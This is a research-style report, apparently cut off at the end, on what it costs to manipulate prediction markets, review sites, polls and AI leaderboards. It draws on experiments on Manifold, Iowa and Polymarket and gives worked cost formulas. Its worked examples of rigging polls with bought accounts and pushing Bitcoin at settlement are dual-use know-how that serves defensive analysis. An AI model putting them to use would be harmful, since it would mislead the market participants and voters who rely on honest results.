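# What it costs to manipulate markets, reviews, votes and rankings

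## What a manipulation price measures

Manipulating a market, a review page, an election or a ranking means pushing its result away from what the participants' honest opinions would have produced. For example, a restaurant owner might buy reviews, a party might pay voters, or a trader might bid up the odds on a candidate. Much of this has a known price, because sellers advertise it or because researchers have tried the manipulation themselves and recorded what they spent. Since these prices are all in money, they are easy to compare and also to misread.

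Take two of them. In the year to July 2025 a text-message verification, the step that lets someone open a fake account on an online platform, cost about ten cents on average in the United Kingdom, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). A prediction market is a market in shares that pay out if some event happens, so that the share price can serve as a probability. Moving such a price by four percentage points on the platform Manifold cost $15.72 on average in the trades that Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) describe in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*

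The ten cents and the $15.72 measure different things, so they don't show that a market is some 150 times harder to manipulate than a social network. Ten cents is the asking price for one fake account, which on its own changes nothing that anyone cares about. The $15.72 is what two economists actually spent to produce the whole effect, and the shares they bought with it might have paid out more than they cost.

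### Outlay and net cost

The outlay is the money or effort a manipulator must spend before recovering anything. The net cost is the outlay minus what the manipulator expects to get back.

In a hypothetical market, each share pays $1 if the mayor wins re-election. The price is 50 cents, and the mayor's true chance of winning is 50%. A manipulator spends $83.20 on 160 shares, an average of 52 cents each, raising the price to 54 cents. The shares return $80 on average, so the expected net cost is $3.20, under 4% of the outlay. The actual result is either a $76.80 gain or an $83.20 loss. If the mayor's true chance were 60%, the same shares would return $96 on average, and the manipulator would expect a profit.

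In theory, the net cost can fall to zero. Some cryptocurrencies use "proof of work", in which computers compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared ledger and earn a reward for each block. An attacker can rent enough computing power to rewrite the latest blocks and cancel a payment already made, and the rewritten blocks earn rewards too. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020) calculates the net cost of such an attack. Let R be the normal value of the rewards. Renting so much power at once raises the rent by a fraction κ, so the attacker spends (1 + κ)R. The attack also lowers the currency's value by a fraction Δ, so the rewards bring back (1 − Δ)R. The net cost is the difference, (κ + Δ)R. With rewards of $100,000, a 2% rise in rent and a 5% fall in the currency, the attacker spends $102,000 and gets back $95,000, a net cost of $7,000. If neither effect occurs, the net cost is zero, though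 the paper treats this result as probably unrealistic.

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015), which credits the idea to Andrew Miller, describes a bribe that can succeed without being paid. The target is SchellingCoin, a proposed voting scheme that pays each participant a sum P for giving the same answer as the majority. A briber promises slightly more than P to anyone who gives the false answer, but only if the false answer loses. Voters who expect the true answer to win now earn more by lying, and voters who expect the false answer to win must also lie to be in the majority. So everyone lies, the false answer wins, and the briber owes nothing. The briber still needs a large sum of money, since nobody would believe the promise unless the money was ready.

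The outlay limits who can attack, because attackers must have the money when they attack, while the net cost affects whether doing so is worthwhile.

### Units, effects and time

Sellers charge for things they can count, such as accounts, reviews or followers, but buyers want a result, such as a better rating, a higher rank or a changed vote. The price per effect is the cost of one unit of that result.

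Suppose a candidate pays 100 voters $20 each. Sixty would have voted for the candidate anyway, and fifteen take the money and vote as they please. The candidate has spent $2,000 to change 25 votes, or $80 each, which is four times the price of a unit. Now suppose a café buys 40 five-star reviews at $10 each, the site deletes ten, and the café's rating rises from 3.9 to 4.1 stars. The price per effect is $200 for a tenth of a star. In the invented market above, the price per effect is $20.80 per percentage point counting outlay, or 80 cents counting net cost.

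We can compare each price with what the effect is worth to the person paying, but we can't compare the prices of a tenth of a star and a changed vote directly, because the two effects have no common unit. An average price also doesn't reliably predict the price of further manipulation, since the next tenth of a star may cost less than the last one, or far more.

Persistence is the share of a manipulated change that remains after a stated time. If a manipulator moves the mayor's price from 50 to 54 and traders push it back to 51 within a day, the persistence is 25% at one day. Whether that is a failure depends on the manipulator's purpose. A campaign that wants a headline about its rising odds needs the change to last an hour. A shop that wants a good rating through December needs it to last weeks, and will have to keep paying for fake reviews if the site keeps deleting them. The inputs also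 last for different lengths of time. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang et al., 2015) notes that a solved CAPTCHA (the puzzle a website sets to keep out automated programs) works once, whereas a hijacked account works until its owner gets it back.

### Asked, paid, offered and simulated

An asking price is what a seller of manipulation advertises, whether or not anyone pays it or the goods work. It can be misleadingly high or low. Thomas and colleagues found that the main CAPTCHA-solving services charged $1 to $2 per thousand while others charged upwards of $20, and they regard telling valid prices from inflated ones as an unsolved problem. At the low end, Herley and Florêncio's *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009) examines chat channels where stolen card numbers worth thousands of dollars were offered for a few dollars or less. Buyers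 there could not check the goods before paying, and many sellers simply took the money. Such a market drives honest sellers away, they argue, so the advertisements are a poor guide to what trades take place or what the goods are worth. Buyers of fake accounts face some of the same trouble. When the Cambridge team tried verifications from one large vendor, they worked only about a fifth of the time.

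A paid price is the amount that changed hands in an observed deal. This is better evidence, but deals come to light because someone got caught or agreed to talk, and those deals may differ from the ones that stay hidden. The payment may also have covered more than the manipulation.

An offered price is what a buyer publicly promises to pay. The usual example is a bug bounty, a software company's reward for reports of flaws in its product. The buyer sets the price, often to fit a budget. If nobody claims the money, it is hard to know whether the task costs more than the offer or whether nobody tried.

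One way round this is to raise the offer until someone takes it. *The Price of Forgery* (Porobov, 2026) proposes this for online identity checks. Anyone who has passed the check may declare their own account fake and collect a payment, which rises gradually until forgers start cashing in fake accounts in batches. The payment at that point is the "price of forgery", and it depends on the size of the pot as well as on the check. Forgers have to cover their fixed costs and desired profit from the accounts they cash in, so they will accept less per account when the pot is big enough to pay for thousands. Porobov notes that a pot of $10 would hardly tempt anyone, while one of $1 million might pay for developing new methods.

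A simulated cost comes from replaying an attack on stored data rather than on the live system. The simulation harms nobody, and anyone can repeat it. But stored data do not react to the attack, so no moderator notices the odd pattern, and no defence switches on partway through unless the researcher has programmed one.

### Adding up the cost

Most of the manipulations in question have the same few ingredients, and one sum covers them:

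**cost = (accounts × price per account) + (actions × cost per action) + preparation + expected penalties**

The first three terms follow the cost model for rigging leaderboards in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). The fourth comes from the economics of crime. Schechter and Smith define it in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003) as the probability of conviction times the fine, with any other punishment converted into money.

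Imagine a baker who wants to win a city's online poll for best bakery and reckons that 600 extra votes will do it.

- **Accounts.** The site blocks an account after 20 votes, so the baker needs 30 accounts. At 50 cents each they cost $15.
- **Actions.** Each vote requires a solved CAPTCHA and a fresh internet address, together two cents. Six hundred votes cost $12.
- **Preparation.** A programmer charges $150 for a script that casts the votes. The baker pays this once, however many votes follow.
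- **Expected penalties.** There is a 5% chance that the organisers find out, and the scandal would cost the bakery $2,000 in lost trade. The expected penalty is 5% of $2,000, or $100.

The total is $277, but only the first three terms, which add up to $177, are outlay. Any penalty would come later, and it counts towards net cost because it reduces what the baker can expect to have left. The baker recovers nothing in this example, so the net cost is the full $277.

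The count of actions should include those that achieve nothing. If a voting page picked bakeries at random and showed the baker's own only one time in ten, the baker would have to pay for about 6,000 visits to get 600 useful votes.

The number of accounts is the number of actions divided by the limit per account, rounded up. A site can therefore raise the cost by tightening the limit, but how much it gains depends on what an account costs. For the same 600 votes:

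| Votes allowed per account | Accounts needed | Total at 50 cents per account | Total at 10 cents per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | $262.50 | $262.10 |
| 20 | 30 | $277 | $265 |
| 5 | 120 | $322 | $274 |
| 1 | 600 | $562 | $322 |

When accounts cost 50 cents each, limiting each account to one vote more than doubles the manipulator's cost compared with having no limit. When accounts cost ten cents, the same limit adds about $60. This is why sites pair limits with measures that make accounts more expensive, such as asking for a phone number. Thomas and colleagues describe the technical protections against automated sign-ups as essentially financial barriers.

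Limits also restrict honest users. One vote each is reasonable for a bakery poll but too few for a site that wants its visitors to make many comparisons. A daily limit also gives less protection than it seems to, because a patient attacker can reuse the same accounts the next day. If the 20 votes were a daily allowance and the poll ran for ten days, the baker would need only three accounts.

The sum also assumes that the thousandth account costs as much as the first, which is doubtful. In a Sybil attack, an attacker runs many identities while pretending to be many people. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) shows that for some kinds of resource, the attacker can gain influence at "sublinear" cost, so that twice the influence costs less than twice as much. Attackers can achieve this by copying identities, delegating or pooling. A single SIM card, for example, can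 verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, according to the Cambridge team. Multiplying a list price by a large number of accounts therefore probably overstates what a big operator pays.

### Cost against payoff

The payoff is what the manipulation is worth to the person paying for it. From here on, the economic test is that a rational attacker stops when the net cost exceeds the payoff. *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* expresses much the same test as a ratio, with an attack being worthwhile only if the value of the goal divided by the cost of identities exceeds a critical level that varies with the application.

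Suppose winning the poll would bring the baker $400 in extra profit, after allowing for the chance that the scheme fails. With 50-cent accounts, the baker would go ahead under a limit of 20 or five votes per account, but not under a limit of one. With ten-cent accounts, the baker would go ahead under all three limits. So we can't judge whether $277 is a high cost, or whether the poll is well protected, without some idea of what winning is worth.

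The payoff need not come from a single target. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) values an attack on software as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the code to exploit it. The baker's $150 script would look cheap to somebody selling victories in fifty cities, at $3 a city. Schechter and Smith work out what such a reusable trick is worth to a thief who robs similar victims one after another:

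**value of the trick = (expected loot per theft − expected fine per theft) ÷ chance that each theft exposes the trick**

If each theft brings in $60 on average after the expected fine, and carries a 10% chance of exposing the method, the method is worth $600, because it lasts ten thefts on average. If the chance of exposure doubles, the method is worth $300, even if the thief is no more likely to be convicted. A defender who can't make each attack more expensive can still reduce the number of attacks by exposing the method sooner.

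All this assumes that the attacker is after financial gain. Schechter and Smith assume this of thieves but explicitly not of terrorists. A government meddling in a foreign election, or a fan who wants a favourite to win, may place a value on success that outsiders can't estimate. In practice, the payoff is often the least certain number in the comparison.

People who evaluate AI systems have started to want manipulation prices. Developers cite public rankings in which visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and readers of those rankings would like to know how much it would cost to rig them. A cost in dollars also lets defenders compare protections by how much each one adds to an attacker's expenses. Porobov makes a similar case about identity checks, which have no shared public figure for what each one costs to break.

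This report looks for attack-cost estimates. An attack-cost estimate is the lowest cost found for changing a system's output by a stated amount, for a stated time, at a stated date. An example is "$500 to lift a model one place for a week, as of March 2026". The estimate is only an upper limit on the true minimum, because somebody may already know a cheaper way. It needs a date because account prices change and sites update their defences.

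## Experiments that moved prediction-market prices

Estimating the cost of an attack requires knowing how much was spent, what effect it had and how long the effect lasted. Randomised experiments provide all three. Researchers know how much they spent because they used their own money. They randomly choose which markets to push up and which to push down, so if prices in the two groups still differ a month later, the trades are the likely cause. Prediction markets suit these experiments because there are thousands of them, many are cheap to trade in, and all publish their prices.

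A prediction market usually sells two kinds of share. A yes share pays one unit of currency, such as a dollar, if the event happens, and a no share pays the same if it doesn't. Someone who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain by buying yes shares at anything below 70 cents, and each purchase pushes the yes price up. Someone more doubtful buys no shares, which pushes the yes price down. Many studies have found these prices at least as accurate as polls and expert forecasts, so journalists, campaigns and companies rely on them, which gives people a reason to manipulate them.

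### How a market maker sets the price

A small market may have nobody selling at the moment when somebody wants to buy. Manifold gets round this with an automated market maker, a program that will always trade, at a price that a formula determines. Rasooly and Rozzi set out the formula in its simplest form, the constant-product rule. The program holds a reserve of y yes shares and n no shares, and the price of a yes share is:

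**price = n ÷ (n + y)**

When a trader spends x units on yes shares, the program creates x new yes shares and x new no shares. It can do this safely because a pair pays out exactly one unit whatever happens. It adds both lots to its reserves, then hands over yes shares until the product of the two reserves is back at its old value. The trader therefore receives q shares, where:

**(y + x − q) × (n + x) = y × n**

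In a market with 1,000 yes shares and 1,000 no shares, the price is 50% and the product of the two reserves is 1,000,000. A manipulator spends 105.5 units on yes shares. The reserve of no shares rises to 1,105.5, and the reserve of yes shares falls to about 904.5 to keep the product the same. The manipulator gets the difference between the two reserves, 201 yes shares, and the new price is 1,105.5 ÷ 2,010, or 55%. If the true chance is 50%, those shares return 100.5 units on average, so the expected loss is only about 5 units.

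Larger moves in the same market look like this:

| Price moved from 50% to | Outlay | Yes shares bought | Expected loss if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 105.5 | 201 | 5 |
| 60% | 225 | 408 | 21 |
| 75% | 732 | 1,155 | 155 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 2,667 | 667 |

Moving the price ten points instead of five roughly doubles the outlay but quadruples the expected loss, because the manipulator buys the extra shares at prices further above their value. All these figures scale with the reserves, so a market with 10,000 shares of each kind would cost ten times as much to move.

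The formula also determines how much other traders can earn by reversing the manipulation. A trader who moves the price back from 55% to 50% spends 95.5 units on 201 "no" shares. If the true chance is 50%, the trader's expected gain is about 5 units, equal to the manipulator's expected loss. Whether a manipulated price lasts depends a good deal on whether anyone thinks that gain is worth the effort.

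### Shocking 817 markets at random

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. They bought YES shares in the first group until each price had risen by five percentage points, and NO shares in the second until each price had fallen by five points. They left the third group alone as a control. They recorded every price hourly for 30 days, and again after 60 days. The questions covered AI, American politics, the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, football and the Oscars, and an average of 27 people had traded in each market.

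The markets ran on mana, a currency that users could buy at 100 to the dollar and donate to charity at the same rate, but could not convert back into dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets with fewer than ten traders, markets less than a week old, and any market where a five-point move would have cost more than 200 mana. So no trade cost more than about $2, and the 556 trades together cost at most about $1,100. The researchers set this ceiling to stretch their budget, but because of it the experiment can't show how much it would have cost to move the site's larger markets.

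The trades opened a gap of ten points between the markets pushed up and those pushed down. It was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders closed a quarter of the original gap in the first week, but only about another fifth of it over the rest of the 60 days.

The last figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 8 points, because prices drift further apart over time for many reasons. It includes 46 markets that had already been settled, where trades could no longer affect the price. Leaving those out raises the gap to 5.9 points. As of early 2024, then, it cost at most $2 to move the price in a small Manifold market by five points immediately, with a little under three points of that shift remaining after 60 days.

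Some markets recovered faster than others. Rasooly and Rozzi compared the gap that was left after a week in different kinds of market:

| Kind of market | Gap after one week, in points |
|---|---|
| Same question also on Metaculus | 5.3 |
| Not on Metaculus | 7.7 |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 |
| No trading in the previous 24 hours | 8.1 |
| Total volume above the median | 6.9 |
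| Total volume below the median | 8.1 |
| Number of traders above the median | 6.7 |
| Number of traders below the median | 8.3 |

Some of the markets' questions also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, which gave traders a forecast to compare with the price. In those markets, 47% of the shift was reversed within a week, compared with 23% in the rest. But only about 9% of the markets were on Metaculus, and the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Of the comparisons in the table, only the one for recent trading is. The pattern is at least consistent, since the reversal after a week rose to 37% in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), though that still left most of the shift in place.

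One possible explanation for the slow correction is that traders don't try very hard when their winnings go to charity. In late 2024 Manifold opened a set of markets in a currency that users could redeem for dollars, less a 5% fee, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of them. They moved each price by four points this time because they worried that traders who had read the first paper might recognise a series of five-point jumps. They had too few markets for a control group. The average trade cost $15.72, the most expensive cost $175, and the whole experiment cost $1,729.20.

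The gap started at eight points and fell to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six. The data for the full sample end there because Manifold shut down the dollar markets. Each point of immediate movement cost about $3.90, and each point that remained on the sixth day cost about $6.80. Prices seem to have corrected faster here than in the main experiment, but the dollar markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, traders undid 43% of the shift in the dollar markets and 51% in the mana markets. Real money doesn't seem to have made much difference, though 110 markets are too few to rule one out.

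### Trades that faded within a day

Earlier field experiments had found that prices recover much faster. In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on horses at racetracks, then cancelled them before the race. Racetrack betting is pari-mutuel, meaning that the winners share a pool of all the stakes, so a horse's odds depend on its share of the pool. Camerer compared each horse with a similar one in the same position before the bet. The odds moved visibly while the bets were in place, but after he cancelled them, the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant.

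This manipulation required an outlay of up to $1,000 but had no net cost. It also tested a narrower effect than the Manifold experiments. Cancelling a bet removes its direct effect on the odds, so any lasting effect had to come from other bettors reacting to what they took for inside information. A few apparently did, since the temporary bets tended slightly to draw money to the horse. On Manifold, the researchers kept their shares, so other traders had to spend money to move the price back.

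*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) describes an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange that the University of Iowa runs for research. During the 2000 presidential campaign, one of the two researchers made 11 planned trades, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose whether to back the Democrat or the Republican. The trades came to $3,116, about 2% of the total volume, on an exchange with around a thousand active investors. The experimenter traded late in the evening, which should have favoured the manipulator because few people were watching and nobody could easily check whether some news had just broken.

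The trades raised the price of the shares by about 4% within half an hour. Half of that increase was gone within two hours and all of it within twelve. Trades in the second half of the campaign had an effect of around 8%, which took a full day to wear off.

The exchange offered two linked contracts, one on who would win the most votes and one on each candidate's share of the vote. This let Rhode and Strumpf check whether other investors mistook a trade in one contract for real news. If they had, they should also have moved the price of the other contract, but they barely did. When the experimenter traded in both contracts at once, as someone with a genuine tip might, the effect lasted about a day.

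A typical trade of $240 moved the price of Iowa's winner contract by 2.5 cents, at a cost of nearly $100 a point in year-2000 dollars. That is about 25 times the cost of moving the average dollar market on Manifold, and the Iowa price recovered within a day. The Iowa evidence is thinner, though, because it comes from 11 trades in one election, compared with 817 markets on Manifold.

### Manipulators in the laboratory

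In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the right price, which nobody can know for a real election. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes two earlier experiments in which manipulation failed. In the first, by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006), some traders earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders knew that they wanted a high price and allowed for it, so the market was no less accurate. The second experiment added observers who watched the market and guessed the outcome, and it paid manipulators for each observer who guessed the outcome the manipulators wanted. Prices and guesses were as good as they were without manipulators.

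Deck and colleagues suspected that these manipulators had been too weak. The manipulators bore their own trading losses, and since several of them shared the same goal, each could leave the expensive trading to the others. Deck and colleagues therefore designed their new experiment to favor the manipulators.

Eight traders dealt in a share worth 100 if a hidden event was "black" and 0 if it was "white". Each got a private hint that was right two times in three. If six of the eight hints pointed to black, the chance of black was 94%, so a market that pooled the hints perfectly would price the share at 94. Forecasters watched the trading and divided a budget between the two outcomes, earning more the better they guessed.

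The experimenters added a manipulator who knew the true answer, held a third of all the cash in the market, and earned nothing from trading. The manipulator was paid only for how much the forecasters put on the wrong event, receiving $6.25 for a round in which they misplaced half their budget and $12.50 if they misplaced all of it.

The manipulation worked. Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the ideal price was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.59 in a second version where traders had extra cash. With manipulators, it was 0.02, so the price carried practically no information. Experienced forecasters then did no better than guessing, and inexperienced ones did worse than guessing because they followed the price.

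The manipulators also made money in almost 70% of their rounds, even though they had no incentive to, while the ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their starting cash. This may be partly because the manipulators knew the answer. But Deck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz (2010), in which a robot that had no information about the answer also made a profit by buying early and selling late. Relying on manipulators to lose money is therefore a less reliable defence than it seems.

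The manipulators took part in 57% of the trades but placed only 22% of the bids and offers, because they often accepted prices that others had posted. The standing bids and offers stayed informative, and the best forecasters used those and ignored the price. A cleverer manipulator would presumably post false bids as well.

This experiment shows that a determined manipulator can ruin a market, but it is a poor guide to how often that would happen or what it would cost. Each treatment was a single session with eight traders, and the design deliberately favoured the attacker. Deck and colleagues leave open how much less than a third of the cash would have been enough to ruin the market.

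### Why some prices recover and others don't

The size of the shock can't explain why the price changes lasted longer on Manifold than in Iowa, because the Iowa trades moved the price by less and their effect still wore off within a day. Rasooly and Rozzi think their Manifold shocks worked partly because a five-point change left the price looking plausible, while a huge jump would look suspicious and draw traders in. They did not test this, as every shock in each experiment was the same size.

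The amount of money available to bet against a price shock explains more about how much of it is reversed. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market using the constant-product rule with reserves of 1,000, in which 11 traders each had 100 units and held widely differing opinions. After a five-point shock, the traders undid only about 40% of it. They responded to the wrong price, but caution and limited funds restricted how much each would bet. With 61 traders, the correction reached 82%.

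The reward for correcting the price also matters, and on Manifold it was tiny. In the most expensive market that Rasooly and Rozzi allowed, a five-point move cost 200 mana. If the price had started near 50% and been right, a trader who moved it all the way back could expect to gain about 10 mana, or ten cents. In the average dollar market, the expected gain would be around 60 cents. With so little to gain, it is not very surprising that traders had not fully corrected the prices after two months.

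Traders who see a price rise may also suspect that someone knows something, and raise their own estimates. In the simulations, traders who based their new estimate 80% on the price and 20% on their own opinion undid only 16% of the shock, and those who relied entirely on the price undid none of it. This fits the quicker recovery of questions that were also on Metaculus, and the results from Iowa, where polls and news gave traders plenty of other evidence about the election. Regular bettors at the racetrack probably had firm views about the horses, too.

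The trading system probably contributes too. Investors on the Iowa exchange trade with one another by posting offers. A manipulator who buys up the cheapest offers raises the latest price, but the next investor who sells at the old price brings it back down. With an automated market maker, the price stays where the last trade left it until somebody pays to move it.

These results don't settle what would happen in the very large markets that now attract the most attention. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a shift of a given size to last longer there, since it would cost more to undo and other traders would take such an expensive purchase more seriously. But in their own comparisons, markets with more traders and more volume recovered faster. A five-point error that cost $100,000 to create would also offer about $5,000 to whoever corrected it, a stronger incentive to trade than ten cents. The experiments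 were far smaller than that, and testing this at that scale would be expensive.

### Can a manipulator make the price more accurate?

Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that manipulation can make a prediction market more accurate. In their model, a manipulator trades partly for profit and partly to bring the price close to a private target. The other traders know that a manipulator may be present but don't know the target.

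The argument has three steps. First, traders allow for whatever push they expect on average. If they assume that a mayor's friends will buy, they mark the price down, and the expected part of the push has no effect. Second, the unpredictable part makes the price wrong by a random amount, and people who know the true value can profit from the error. Third, those profits give people a reason to find out the true value. Suppose research costing $30 would show that a share is worth 50 cents. If it trades at 55 cents, the researcher must sell 600 shares to cover the cost. If a manipulator has pushed the price to 60 cents, selling 300 is enough. More people then do the research, and their trades can remove more error than the manipulator added.

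The evidence for the first step is mixed. The 2006 laboratory market fits it well, since the other traders knew which way the manipulators wanted to move the price and offset their effect. In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, traders knew that a manipulator might be active but not in which direction, and they failed to correct the price.

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, helped test the second step with an agent-based model, a simulation in which a hundred artificial traders with different budgets receive noisy information about an election and bet on it. They then added a "whale", a trader with a large part of the money and a fixed, mistaken view of what a share is worth.

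In a simplified version of the model, each trader's order is proportional to their money and to the gap between their own valuation and the price. The price stops moving when the whale's purchases equal everyone else's sales, and at that point:

**price error = whale's share of the money × whale's error about the value**

A whale who has 40% of the money and values a share at 60 cents when it is worth 50 holds the price 4 cents too high. Smart and colleagues found that a whale needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error in the simulations, and they read this as a sign of considerable resilience.

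The 40% figure depends heavily on the whale's valuation being wrong by only ten points. By the same formula, a whale willing to treat the shares as worth 90 cents could hold the price 5 points too high with an eighth of the money. The formula is approximate and becomes less reliable as the whale's error grows, but a real manipulator has good reason to overpay. The whale's share of the money is also hard to measure outside a model. In the simulation every trader reconsiders at every step, whereas on Manifold most users, who held most of the money, were not watching any particular market, which may explain why a couple of dollars had such a large effect.

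In the simulation, well-informed traders earned a higher return when a whale was in the market, which supports Hanson and Oprea on profits. The distortion lasted longer when the other traders were slow to change their minds. Moderate copying of the market price did little harm, but when traders relied on it completely, the price swung back and forth and recovered more slowly. Deck and colleagues found instead that ordinary traders lost money to the manipulator, but those traders had only one weak hint each, while the manipulator knew the answer.

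The whole argument depends on the third step, which none of these studies tests. The artificial traders have a fixed level of expertise. The laboratory traders were given hints and couldn't get better ones. People on Manifold could have done research, but hardly anyone would do it for ten cents. The argument seems most plausible for a large market that runs for months on a question where research can turn up something new, and least plausible for a small market on an obscure question, which is also the cheapest kind to manipulate.

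### When suspicion is enough

Someone who manipulates a price usually wants to influence a decision, and people who know this may stop trusting the price. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, tested how far such distrust goes. In each round of their experiment, one of three states was true. The experimenters ruled out one false state for four traders and the other false state for four others, so the traders could identify the true state only by combining their information. They bought and sold three securities, one for each state.

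Four other participants, the managers, saw the prices at which trades took place and voted on a policy. Choosing the policy that matched the true state earned each manager 400 points, and choosing either of the others lost 400. They could also vote to keep the status quo, for a guaranteed 100. Backing a policy therefore made sense only if it had more than a 62.5% chance of being right.

In some rounds, two of the traders were manipulators, who would earn 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half the sessions, everyone learned at the start of each round whether manipulators were present. In the other half, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators being present.

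In the second kind of session, suspicion alone reduced the managers' earnings, even when there turned out to be no manipulators. In those rounds, the security for the true state had the highest price 95% of the time. If the managers had always chosen the policy with the highest price, they would have averaged about 360 points, against 100 for the status quo. They were reluctant to do so, and gave up 37% of what the right policy could have earned them.

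The cost of moving a price can therefore overstate the cost of making the market useless. A sales department that dislikes an internal forecast might not need to buy any shares if it can persuade the board that somebody else has been buying them. Choo and colleagues did not test rumours of this kind, and the managers in their experiment were students playing for about £20 each, so the size of the effect in a real boardroom is unknown.

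When manipulators were present, the highest price indicated the true state in 75% of rounds if everyone knew about them and 68% otherwise. Following the price would still have earned more than the status quo, roughly 200 and 145 points a round respectively. But the managers often ignored the price or voted for something else, and earned less than the 100 points they could have had without looking at the market.

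## Manipulation found in trading records

When researchers don't know the manipulator, they have to infer the spending and the motive from trading records, which contain only prices, sizes and times. But these records let them study people who risked their own money for their own gain, often in much larger markets than an experimenter could afford to disturb.

The most detailed study of this kind is *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026). It covers Polymarket, a prediction market that records every trade on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read.

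### A five-minute bet on Bitcoin

Polymarket opens a new contract on the price of Bitcoin every five minutes. An "up" share pays $1 if Bitcoin ends the five minutes at or above its starting price, and a "down" share pays $1 if it ends lower. The price comes from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges into one. Until 6 August 2026, Polymarket compared just two readings, one at the start of the five minutes and one at the end.

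Suppose Bitcoin starts a window at $80,000 and is at $79,990 ten seconds before the end. Up shares cost ten cents, and a trader has bought 10,000 of them for $1,000. In the last few seconds, the trader buys $1.7 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. If that lifts the price by $10, the shares pay $10,000. The trader then sells the Bitcoin at a loss of, say, 0.05%, or $850. If this works one time in three, the trader spends $1,850 per attempt and collects about $3,300 on average.

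Chainlink's use of many exchanges gives less protection than one might expect, because traders who profit from price differences between exchanges keep the prices within a few hundredths of a percent of one another. A sudden rise on Binance therefore soon spreads to the rest.

Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi described the same strategy in 1992 for cash-settled futures. A trader takes a position in a contract, then trades the underlying asset to move the price on which the contract settles. The trader profits if the gain on the contract exceeds the loss on the asset.

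The manipulator's effect on the price doesn't need to last nearly as long here as in the experiments on Manifold and in Iowa. Other traders can still profit by pushing the price of Bitcoin back, but if they do so five seconds after the window closes, the contract has already settled.

### Traces of a late push

Polymarket introduced its short Bitcoin contracts in stages, which gave Dai and colleagues three periods to compare. There were no short contracts from July to early October 2025. Polymarket began offering fifteen-minute contracts on 9 October and four-hour contracts soon afterwards. It added five-minute contracts on 12 February 2026, and the main sample ends on 8 April.

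The researchers divided every five minutes of Binance trading into ten-second slices. For each slice, they measured the gap between the dollar amounts that buyers and sellers traded, regardless of which was larger. In the first period, before the five-minute contract went live, the last slice looked like the others. After it went live, the gap in the last slice, relative to the earlier slices, was 50% larger than before. Price movements in the last slice were 15% larger.

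About a tenth of the final price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, which had not happened before the launch. A price that moves on real news should not reverse like this. The pattern was strongest where a push would be most useful, in the about 6% of windows where the up share cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. In those windows, the final imbalance was 3.9 times as large as in the others, after allowing for their usual activity, and about a quarter of the price movement reversed.

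Dai and colleagues looked for the windows most likely to contain a push by dividing the imbalance in the last ten seconds by the typical imbalance earlier in the same window. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 windows, as manipulated. Because that cut-off is a convention, 1,613 is not an estimate of how many windows were manipulated. The labelled windows were otherwise quiet and occurred disproportionately often at night and on weekends, when a given sum moves the price further.

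When the late trading went against the side that Polymarket traders favoured, the underdog won far more often than usual:

| Price of the favoured side ten seconds before the end | Underdog wins in normal windows | Underdog wins when a large late push backs it |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% |
| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% |

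The last row is weaker evidence of manipulation than it looks. Heavy buying just before the end helps the up side whatever the buyer's motive, and a burst of trading on real news would also overturn some near-certain outcomes. The normal windows aren't directly comparable, because they exclude the largest late bursts and include trading in both directions. The table is good evidence that large late trades could decide the contract, but the case that people made them for that purpose depends more on the timing, the reversals and the concentration in undecided windows.

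Hedging doesn't plausibly explain the Bitcoin purchases. A market maker, someone who continually offers to buy and sell, might buy Bitcoin to cover the risk of having sold a lot of up shares. But the market makers' net position in the suspect windows was only about 1,350 shares, on which they could lose at most about $1,400. That is far too little risk to justify a hedge of more than a million dollars of Bitcoin. They also built up the position steadily through the window, while the Bitcoin trades came almost entirely at the end.

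### What a push cost

In the suspect windows, purchases and sales of Bitcoin in the last ten seconds differed by $1.7 million on average. This is the best available estimate of the outlay, but it is imprecise. It is the net of everyone's trades on Binance, and a few very large bursts of trading probably raise the average well above the typical amount.

Dai and colleagues identified 821 of about 243,000 Polymarket wallets as likely manipulators. Together, these wallets gained $8.2 million in the suspect windows, or $5,096 per window, before Polymarket's fees and any losses on Bitcoin.

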